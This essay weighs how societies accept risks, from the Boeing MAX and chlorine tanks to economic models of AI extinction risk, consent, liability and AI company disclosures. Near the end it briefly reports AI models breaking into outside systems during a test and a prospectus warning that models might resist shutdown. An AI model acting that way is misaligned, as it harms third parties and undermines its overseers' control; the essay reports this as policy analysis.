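On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers projected that the MAX fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people, if Boeing never corrected the software that had pushed the nose down. They projected this even accounting for the emergency instructions that the FAA had already sent to pilots. The MAX kept flying, and a second one crashed three months later.

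According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA's projection of 15 crashes covered 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, while only 387 were in service by March 2019. The FAA had already decided to require a new design, and it expected Boeing to have the correction ready by July 2019. It therefore accepted the risk of flying a much smaller fleet for about eight months. That decision still looks unsafe, but less callous than knowingly accepting 15 crashes, which is how people often interpret it.

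The committee does not calculate that risk, but its figures allow a rough estimate:

- Total use assumed: 4,800 aircraft × 30 years = 144,000 aircraft-years
- Projected rate: 144,000 ÷ 15 = one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years
- Use before the correction, with about 400 aircraft on average: 400 × 8/12 = about 270 aircraft-years
- Chance of another crash in that time: 270 ÷ 9,600 = about 3 per cent

Good Morning America puts the fleet's life at about 45 years instead of 30, which would lower the answer to about 2 per cent.

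A 3 per cent chance of killing a planeload of people is very high for aviation. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the projected rate was one crash in about 29 million flight hours, roughly 35 times what the airliner standard allows for a single fault. Regulators tolerate a higher risk for a short time while a manufacturer corrects a defect, because otherwise they would have to ground aircraft constantly. But Boeing delivered nearly 150 new aircraft between the two crashes, so the exposure kept growing.

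The estimate also depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when the software misfired. Boeing had some evidence against this, which it did not share with the FAA. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. One slow pilot does not establish a failure rate, but at a rate of one in ten, the projected number of crashes would have been ten times as high, and the chance of another crash before July would have been about 24 per cent.

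The FAA's engineers presented their analysis to a review board in Seattle. The committee could not find out which of the agency's senior leaders saw it. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he had told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, told Congress that no number of accidents was acceptable and that the agency had not yet known the root cause. He later wrote that the FAA did know after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered the software. His strict-sounding answer about the number of accidents did not help his staff decide whether a 3 per cent risk was too high.

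### Rules for withdrawing acceptance

A decision to accept a risk should therefore come with a written list of the assumptions behind it, the events that would reopen it, and the name of someone who can withdraw it. For the chlorine tank, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Event that reopens the decision | What the waterworks does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The detector closes the valve at least 99 times in 100 | Two failures in 300 tests | Keeps someone at the valve day and night |
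| The detector and the valve cannot fail together | Any fault that disables both | Empties the tank |
| No more than 200 people live within reach of the gas | A proposal for new houses | Asks the council to wait for a new calculation |
| No safer disinfectant works as well for a similar price | A new product, or five years without a comparison | Carries on, but compares the options within three months |

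The trigger for reopening the decision on the detector, two failures in 300 tests, has to balance false alarms against missed warnings. If the detector's true failure rate is one in 1,000 tests, it has about a 4 per cent chance of failing at least twice in 300, so the waterworks will rarely reopen the decision unnecessarily. If the true rate is one in 50, twice what the safety case allows, the chance of at least two failures is 98 per cent. Waiting for five failures would lower the chance of detecting this higher rate to about 71 per cent.

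Nuclear plants already have rules of this kind. An American reactor's licence lists the equipment that must be working and sets how long the plant may run without it. If an emergency cooling pump breaks down, for example, the operators may have three days to repair it before they must begin to shut the reactor down. Nobody has to persuade a manager that the pump matters, because the NRC and the owner settled that before it broke.

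Such a rule also determines who has the burden of proof. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the engineers found they had to prove the launch was unsafe, which they could not do with the data they had. If the written rule had forbidden launching in colder weather than any previous successful launch, the managers would have had to prove the launch was safe.

The person who can withdraw acceptance of a risk needs to receive the bad news about it and should not be responsible for the schedule. The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident recommended that NASA give control of safety waivers to an independent engineering authority. The FAA could have required that any projection above a certain number of deaths go directly to its head of safety, who would have had to ground the aircraft or sign a statement explaining why he was letting it fly.

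An independent official may be too cautious, since people will blame her for an accident but seldom for a delay. So she should also have to record the harm that stopping would do, including any danger from what people would use instead. In Japan's case, that harm would have included cold homes.

Acceptance of a risk can also expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent by neglect, but renewal can become routine. In July 1985 NASA formally barred further Shuttle launches until it had dealt with the damaged seals. The manager in charge then waived the bar for each flight, including *Challenger*'s last. A second waiver for the same fault should require new evidence and a different person's signature.

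## Weighing a risk of irreversible catastrophe against large benefits

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and the only way to deflect it has a 1 per cent chance of doing the same. The possible loss from a failed deflection is unbounded, but refusing to try would be absurd. An unbounded risk may therefore be worth taking when the alternative is worse. The decision is harder when people could either continue with ordinary life or accept a chance of losing everything in return for a large improvement.

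### The break-even formula

Let the value of declining the gamble be 1, the value of success V, and the value of losing everything 0. If the chance of losing everything is *p*, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) × V on average, which is at least as much as declining when *p* is at most 1 − 1/V.

If success would make the future 1.5 times as good (V = 1.5), the highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent. If it would make the future 2 per cent better (V = 1.02), the highest acceptable risk is about 2 per cent. The arithmetic is simple, so most of the disagreement is about V.

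The formula can also be used to calculate V from the highest risk someone would accept. Arthur Compton, who ran part of the American atomic bomb project, said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. That limit implies a V of only 1.000003. Compton feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so he can hardly have thought success was worth so little to the people alive at the time. He may have counted humanity's whole future as part of the possible loss, in which case even winning the war would add only a tiny fraction to the value of that future. Or he may have thought that such a bet shouldn't be judged by averages.

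### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones defines V as total wellbeing with AI divided by total wellbeing without it.

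To calculate V, he needs a utility function, a rule that converts consumption into wellbeing. He compares several that differ only in γ (gamma), which sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, but if γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling.

Jones sets the scale for wellbeing using American officials' figures for the value of a life, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. With today's consumption *c* set at 1, wellbeing is 6 + ln *c* when γ is 1, and 7 − 1/*c* when γ is 2. Both equal 6 today. As consumption grows, the first rises without limit, but the second never passes 7.

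So when γ is 2, infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than now. If consumption without AI stayed at today's level, V would be 7/6 and the highest acceptable risk would be 14 per cent. But once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would give people about half of that improvement anyway, so the limit falls to about 7 per cent.

| What AI brings if it does not kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
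|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction. In the first row, V falls from about 1.5 to 1.02 only because γ changes. Jones finds it unappealing that someone with γ at or below 1 would accept almost any risk for infinite consumption, and he notes that economists mostly use higher values. That is a sensible reason to choose a higher γ, but anyone who picks γ because the results seem right is partly assuming the conclusion.

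Longer lives make much more difference than wealth when γ is 2 or 3. In the last row, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extinction and medicine both change how many years people live, so the limit on what wealth can do for people hardly matters.

The answer can be just as sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, people choose how many years to run the AI, which adds 10 per cent to consumption each year. The model values what extinction would destroy at six times a year's consumption, so a 2 per cent chance of extinction each year is an expected loss of 12 per cent. That exceeds the gain, so people should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected loss is 6 per cent, which is less than the gain. With γ at 1, they should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming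 55 times richer and accepting a total risk of 33 per cent, but with γ at 2 they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. Jones says he made up both yearly risks.

He also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) adds it to the model, along with economic growth that does not depend on AI. Both make a large immediate risk harder to justify, because people who decline it today still have good prospects. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was best in some cases.

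### Paying to make the gamble safer

A risk can pass the break-even test and still be much larger than necessary, a problem that ALARP addresses in factories. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it less dangerous. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head.

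In his main example, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent, and no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its output every year for ten years, roughly five times the share the United States spends on defence. This would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

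Jones does not know whether money would work this well, so he ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk in the main example were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the country should spend nothing. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones cannot say exactly what the right number is.

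Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation, so his case for this spending doesn't depend on caring about them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. They add that an argument based on the distant future would require extreme sacrifices that no democracy could adopt as policy.

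### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive now should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only those people, although his earlier work did much to persuade others to care about the distant future.

He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die eventually if nothing changes. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The ratio V is then 1,400 ÷ 40, or 35, and launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent.

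If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Discounting future years also lowers the limit. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 today and 1,400 are worth about 33, so V drops from 35 to 1.8 and the limit drops to 44 per cent. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if a system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and is not getting any safer, it is best to launch it at once without discounting, but never to launch it at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

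People can usually delay a launch rather than choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's first timing model, which has no discounting, the average person faces a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of delay, but safety research also makes the launch less dangerous. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3 per cent.

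The best time to launch also depends on age. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch once the risk falls to 48 per cent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13 per cent.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly managed pause could push the work into secret programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

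### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls the paper reckless. He objects that it ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and does not address consent. He also doubts that it reflects what people want even for themselves. He thinks most people, if offered a thousand years of life in exchange for a serious chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, would find the offer ridiculous.

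Bostrom partly allows for this by giving extra years less value as a life gets longer. But the reduction he uses, based on studies in health economics, is mild. Without discounting, it implies that a person should accept up to a 40 per cent chance of dying at once to double her remaining years. Bostrom says that few people would take such a bet at 50 per cent, and many would surely refuse it at 40.

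Another problem is that a plan can raise average life expectancy while killing most people. If a plan were certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, and the plan would pass the simplest version of Bostrom's test. Bostrom does not endorse such a plan, and his later models take more into account, but the example shows that a rise in average life expectancy does little to justify a plan.

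A commenter on the web forum LessWrong expected people to quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in favour of speeding up AI, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's focus on people alive today as the correct approach, but that it may form part of a better view. That is reasonable, since these people matter and some of them would die because of a delay. But the 97 per cent figure depends mostly on his assumption about how long people would live with superintelligence.

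### Whether background risk forces a gamble

If humanity faces a constant yearly chance of destruction from war, disease or other technologies, it will eventually be destroyed. Taking a gamble that would permanently end this danger if it succeeded then offers a better chance of lasting survival than never taking it, even if the gamble has a 90 per cent chance of failing.

This is correct, but it leaves open when to gamble. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the gamble's risk by more than the background risk adds. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the gamble's risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to gamble is after 29 years, when its risk has fallen to just under 1 per cent. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 96 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it gambles at once.

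Under Bostrom's assumptions, the average person facing the same gamble would wait only eight months. A person's chance of dying each year is 25 times the background risk in this example, so she loses much more by waiting. An early launch can therefore serve her interests even when it does not improve humanity's chance of survival.

The background risk may also fall. If it declined by 2 per cent a year, like the one in the earlier table, the total would never exceed 4.9 per cent, however long people waited. Anyone who cares only about humanity's survival should then reject any gamble riskier than that, even if the alternative is never to gamble. Better medicine can have a similar effect for individuals. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and lose less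 than people would by waiting ten years today.

The background risk could also rise during a pause, because AI that falls short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons. In the example above, doubling the background risk to 0.2 per cent would double the acceptable risk of the gamble to nearly 2 per cent, still far below 20 per cent.

The argument assumes that success would end the background risk. If success left even a small constant risk, destruction would still be certain but would come later. The gamble would then offer a longer future, and its supporters would have to show how much longer before anyone could calculate V.

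### The case against betting everything

Nassim Taleb and colleagues reject weighing benefits against the worst risks. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), they distinguish ordinary losses, from which people can recover, from ruin, which is permanent. They argue that repeated small chances of ruin add up, so the benefits of taking each risk do not matter in the long run. They conclude that where harm could be both global and irreversible, the people who want to go ahead must show that doing so is safe.

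Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective environmental protection. Taleb's version is stricter but covers fewer cases. He and his colleagues do not apply it to a small number of nuclear reactors, because they think the harm from an accident would be local.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument about AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). A 50-50 bet that triples the stake on a win is favourable on average, but a gambler who stakes all his money on ten such bets in a row has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of not losing everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to stake, he would risk a quarter of his money each time, and five wins and five losses would leave him with 1.8 times what he started with. Alexander thinks civilisation should likewise take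 many chances on new technology but never stake everything on one.

The break-even formula has the same weakness when people use it repeatedly. Suppose a society is offered ten technologies in succession, each with a V of 1.5 and a 33 per cent risk of losing everything, so that each just passes the test. If it accepted all ten, it would have a 1 in 58 chance of surviving and would be 58 times better off if it survived, so on average it would gain nothing.

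Supporters of a single large gamble can reply that they only want to take it once, and that superintelligence would protect people from later dangers. One bet with a 2 per cent risk is much less dangerous than ten at 50 per cent. But the developers of the next dangerous technology could make the same argument, so it is persuasive only if somebody limits the total risk from all such gambles.

Taleb's rule gives no guidance about the asteroid, where both choices risk ruin. It also depends on deciding which harms could spread without limit. Taleb and his colleagues count genetically modified crops as a source of such harm, although the US National Academies of Sciences found in 2016 that the crops on sale were no riskier to eat than conventional ones. A good safety record cannot rule out a rare disaster, but that is true of almost anything new. Taleb and his colleagues therefore also need a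 credible account of how a modified maize plant could ruin the world, and few biologists think they have one.

### Probabilities nobody can check

Every calculation so far needs a figure for the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that such figures are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting extinction either.

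The published estimates differ enough to reverse the decision. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Only the 0.38 per cent estimate is below Jones's limit for fast growth, which is 1.9 per cent if γ is 3.

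Breakthrough Journal published a broader objection by two critics of environmental alarm, who say they have no special knowledge of AI. They want people to examine how a disaster would happen before putting a number on it. Their example is a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, but treated it as plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why an AI with that much hidden industry could not make more warheads. They add that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. The simple formula counts only the loss of everything, so it would leave out a war that killed a billion people.

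These objections are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but a government must still permit the technology or forbid it. Without estimating the risk, it can choose a V that it can defend and ask whether anyone can show that the risk is below the limit the formula gives. For a V of 1.05, the limit is about 5 per cent, which is 500 times Britain's upper yearly limit for members of the public. Yet with estimates this poor, a developer might be unable to show that the technology meets even the 5 per cent limit.

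## Deciding who may accept a risk on behalf of others

The break-even formula compares a gamble's possible gains with its possible losses as if both fell to the same people. When somebody says that society accepts a technology's risk, the people who gain, the people who could be hurt and the people who decide may be three different groups. Wimberly's encyclopedia entry *Acceptable Risk* (2015) gives the example of a town that raises the ground in one district to protect it from floods. A neighbouring district is now relatively lower, so it is more likely to flood. It is possible that neither district's residents made the decision.

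| Activity | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | The patient | The patient | The patient, on a surgeon's advice |
| Chlorine tank | Everyone who drinks the town's water | People who live downwind | The waterworks and the council |
| Pathogen laboratory | Future patients, the researchers | Potentially anyone | The laboratory, its funders and its regulator |
| Advanced AI | Users, investors, perhaps most people | Potentially anyone | The developer, within whatever the law allows |

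### Why neighbours cannot consent one by one

Consent works fairly well for surgery because the patient fills all three roles. She can also refuse without stopping anyone else from having the operation. A reactor runs for the whole neighbourhood or for nobody, so if everyone had to agree, one person could block it. If 1,000 people live nearby and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who refuses also decides for the others, who may have to burn coal instead.

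If a reactor needed the consent of every neighbour, even someone who didn't mind it could hold out until last and demand almost everything the plant was worth. The owner of a pathogen laboratory could not list everyone who would have to consent, since an escaped virus might reach anyone.

Wimberly traces the modern case for letting people set their own level of risk to Adam Smith, who argued that individuals know their own circumstances better than the state does. This is a good argument for letting a climber risk her own life, but it does not entitle a factory owner to risk his neighbours' lives. People also do not always agree to risks freely. Wimberly reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that discrimination leaves some workers with so few options that employers can make them take risks that others would refuse.

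### What can stand in for consent

*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across everybody, so a landfill can pass if it saves a million households a little money but makes ten families ill. The analysis doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers, though its defenders often argue that the winners gain enough to do so. Under Fischhoff's rule, the landfill's owner would have to reduce the ten families' risk or give them enough in return to outweigh it.

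Fischhoff suggested that a random sample of citizens, working more like a jury than poll respondents, should decide what trade-offs a person with reasonable values would accept. This would avoid asking everyone about every technology. An agency would then apply the citizens' rules. It would set aside people whose risk was negligible, check that everyone else received enough benefit, and adjust the result for fairness. For example, it might demand extra compensation in poor areas, so that companies would not put dangerous plants there just because the residents would settle for less. He compared this to the government's power to buy land for a road at the market price, which stops the owner from holding out for ten times as much.

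The rule protects people from being sacrificed for a greater total benefit, but the people it covers have not agreed to anything. If a woman would do almost anything to avoid radiation, an agency can classify her values as unreasonable and approve a reactor anyway. The rule is also very demanding when people's stakes differ. In Bostrom's calculations, old people should accept a much riskier launch of superintelligence than young people. A rule that has to satisfy both groups would allow only the level of risk that young people should accept.

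Fischhoff discusses future people in a footnote to his proposal. He suggests that citizens could take them into account out of altruism, or that analysts could calculate the consequences for them, which he expects would often be vanishingly small in the distant future. That expectation is plausible for a chemical that breaks down in the soil, but not for extinction.

Hansson proposed a looser test in 2003. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A cyclist, for instance, puts up with the danger from delivery vans because they bring her groceries and because other people put up with the danger from her when she drives. Such a system can work for millions of people because nobody has to calculate or pay for each exposure.

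Much depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system. A company could truthfully tell the people beside its smelter that they benefit from industrial society, but it could say the same in any other poor district. Hansson would presumably answer that a system that keeps putting smelters beside poor people isn't fair, but somebody would still have to decide what fairness requires. Future people can't take part in a mutual exchange of risks because they can't expose us to any. But they inherit roads, medicines and knowledge that earlier generations took risks to obtain, so a fair system could perhaps extend across generations, as long as the risks don't prevent future generations from existing.

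In practice, legislatures and regulators accept most large risks. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, and a legislature can compare the risks of reactors with those of coal, which no neighbour of a reactor could do alone. But a majority can also put a danger where there are few voters. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site it would consider for the country's most radioactive waste. The state's governor vetoed the repository in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode him within months. The repository has still not opened, partly because Nevada kept fighting it.

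Finland gave the municipality asked to host its nuclear waste repository a veto that parliament could not override. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had nuclear reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept the repository. Letting the council decide avoids giving every resident a veto, but it also binds the people whose councillors voted no and everyone who lives there for as long as the waste is dangerous.

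When harm can spread, elections also leave out some of the people at risk. People in other countries and people not yet born cannot vote for the politicians who approve a pathogen laboratory. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can advise and criticise public bodies but not stop them. Fischhoff also doubts that elected representatives and experts know what the public wants, because they can easily report what they would like it to want instead.

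Compensation seems to be the simplest substitute, since people can decide for themselves whether the payment is enough, but in one survey an offer of payment made people less willing to accept a risk. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of an area in central Switzerland where the government was considering a nuclear waste repository. About 51 per cent said they would accept it, but acceptance fell to about 25 per cent when the researchers added an offer of thousands of dollars a year for each resident. Few residents said they had taken the offer as a sign of greater danger. A likelier explanation is that some people who would have accepted the repository as a duty to their country were unwilling to sell their safety. These were survey answers, though, and people might behave differently with real money.

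Compensation also tends to move dangers towards poor people, who will accept smaller payments. A government can set up a fund to compensate future people, but the fund would be no use after a disaster that left nobody to claim the money. At 1.5 per cent a year above inflation, $1 billion would grow to about $4.4 billion in a century if nobody spent it on something else.

### Signing for a risk

Even when an institution has the authority to accept a risk, one person usually has to sign for it. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), grades each hazard by its severity and its probability, and Pentagon rules assign the higher grades to more senior officials. For a hazard that could kill someone, the standard's suggested figures give these results:

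| Chance of the accident over the item's life | Grade | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's head of acquisition |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

A senior official can pay for a redesign or cancel the programme, and once she has accepted a risk in writing, she cannot claim that nobody told her about it. For the two higher grades of risk, a representative of the users must also agree in writing.

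However, engineers can influence who signs. A fatal hazard goes to the head of acquisition if its estimated chance is 1 in 900, but not if it is 1 in 1,100. An engineer could also divide a hazard of 1 in 500 into three of about 1 in 1,500 each, so that none went to her.

A signature is a weaker safeguard when the person who signs will not suffer the harm. Suppose an official who will not be on board an aircraft could delay it for a year to replace a doubtful gearbox. The delay would certainly count against her, but a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash probably never would, and she might have changed jobs by the time a crash happened.

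In November 2023 an American Osprey, an aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, had a gearbox failure and crashed off Japan, killing all eight people on board. The Air Force's investigators found that the programme office in charge of the aircraft had given too little attention to earlier safety assessments and had not adequately shared them with the services that flew it. They also blamed the crew for continuing to fly after several warnings. The crew might have landed sooner if they had known as much about the gearbox as the programme office did.

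In *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety*, Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015) point out that ethical responsibilities do not necessarily match contractual ones. A contractor who gives the programme office an honest risk estimate may have done everything the contract requires, yet know that the crews will never see the estimate. The military standard at least gives users a representative, but a company could copy the procedure for a reactor or an AI system and collect every signature without hearing from anyone outside the company.

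### Who pays if it goes wrong

Who carries a risk depends partly on who would pay for the damage. Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so victims bear the risk that remains even when the company is careful. Strict liability makes the company pay however careful it was. American courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous", such as blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone takes care.

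Suppose the waterworks has taken every reasonable precaution, and the chlorine tank still has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that would do £500 million of damage. The expected loss is £50,000 a year. Under negligence law, the neighbours bear all of it. Strict liability shifts it to the waterworks, but if the waterworks and its insurer could pay only £100 million, they would bear £10,000 a year and the neighbours or the taxpayer would bear the other £40,000.

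Private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents, so in 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. Each reactor site now has $500 million of insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeded that, every reactor owner in the country would have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. Beyond that, Congress would decide what further help to give. Supporters of the cap say that victims of a major accident would be paid faster because they would not have to prove fault. Opponents say that people near a reactor bear part of the owner's risk without being paid for it.

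Even without the cap, owners would not bear all the risk. In 2023 Japan's government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at 9.2 trillion yen, about $65 billion, or four times the American limit. Japanese law sets no limit on what a reactor's owner must pay, but the company that ran Fukushima could not pay that much. The government had to finance the company and took control of it in 2012.

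In July 2026 a legal writer proposed treating advanced AI like dynamite (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*). Porcaro was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Under the proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for all the damage, so a victim could collect from either. Courts would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a field that changes quickly.

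Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for physical harm, while most harm from hacking is financial. The American Law Institute's summary of the doctrine also excludes activities in common use. Millions of people use chatbots, but very few train the most advanced models.

His main example also fits his argument poorly, because he says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If ordinary precautions would have prevented the break-ins, the victims could argue negligence and would not need a special rule. In The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, Bloomberg's editors similarly attribute recent incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. They still want Congress to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders. Strict liability would matter most for accidents that happen despite good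 precautions, and there is little evidence yet about how common those would be.

The company's ability to pay would also matter. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks and had considered setting aside investors' money as well. At the $10 million that American officials put on a life, the insurance would cover at most 30 deaths. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, which would cover about 13,000 deaths. Liability adds no further incentive once damages exceed what a company can pay, and Porcaro accepts that his proposal does not address fears of extinction.

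### What the public says it would accept

Opinion polls let people exposed to a risk speak for themselves, but on AI, pollsters usually ask about rules or speed and seldom about how much risk people would accept. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, surveyed 3,128 adults in the United States. When asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

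That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

These results are good evidence that most Americans want developers to be more cautious. They do not show how cautious, because "proven safe" may mean a one-in-a-million risk to one respondent and no risk at all to another. The choices also did not specify what people would give up, such as getting a cancer drug ten years sooner.

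Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people in China whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, for cars driven either by people or by computers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. Waymo's own figures put the human rate of injury crashes at 5.6 times that of its cars, so its cars would meet this standard if Americans share these attitudes and apply the same standard to injuries.

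Asking people about a small chance of extinction would be harder, because they have no comparable risk in their lives to judge it by. Fischhoff's citizen jury would probably give more reliable answers than a poll, because its members would have time to question experts and compare stated risks with stated benefits.

### What AI companies tell investors

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe what could go wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that its models might resist being shut down and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The section on risks has nearly 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in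 Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

A company can list many risks without being candid about them. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* explains that such warnings help protect a company against later lawsuits and do not mean that it expects each outcome. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

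The warnings that CBS News quotes also contain no probabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one in September 2025, when he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He was including severe misuse and the destabilising of society, so this was not an estimate of extinction. It is still a very large risk for one company's leader to describe while building the technology.

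The warnings are also written for shareholders, so they treat harm to other people mainly as a threat to the business. Anthropic says it may develop models too quickly to make them safe. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the consequences Anthropic lists: safety incidents, regulation, damage to its reputation and harm to its business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexualised images that people had allegedly made with its AI, some of them depicting children.

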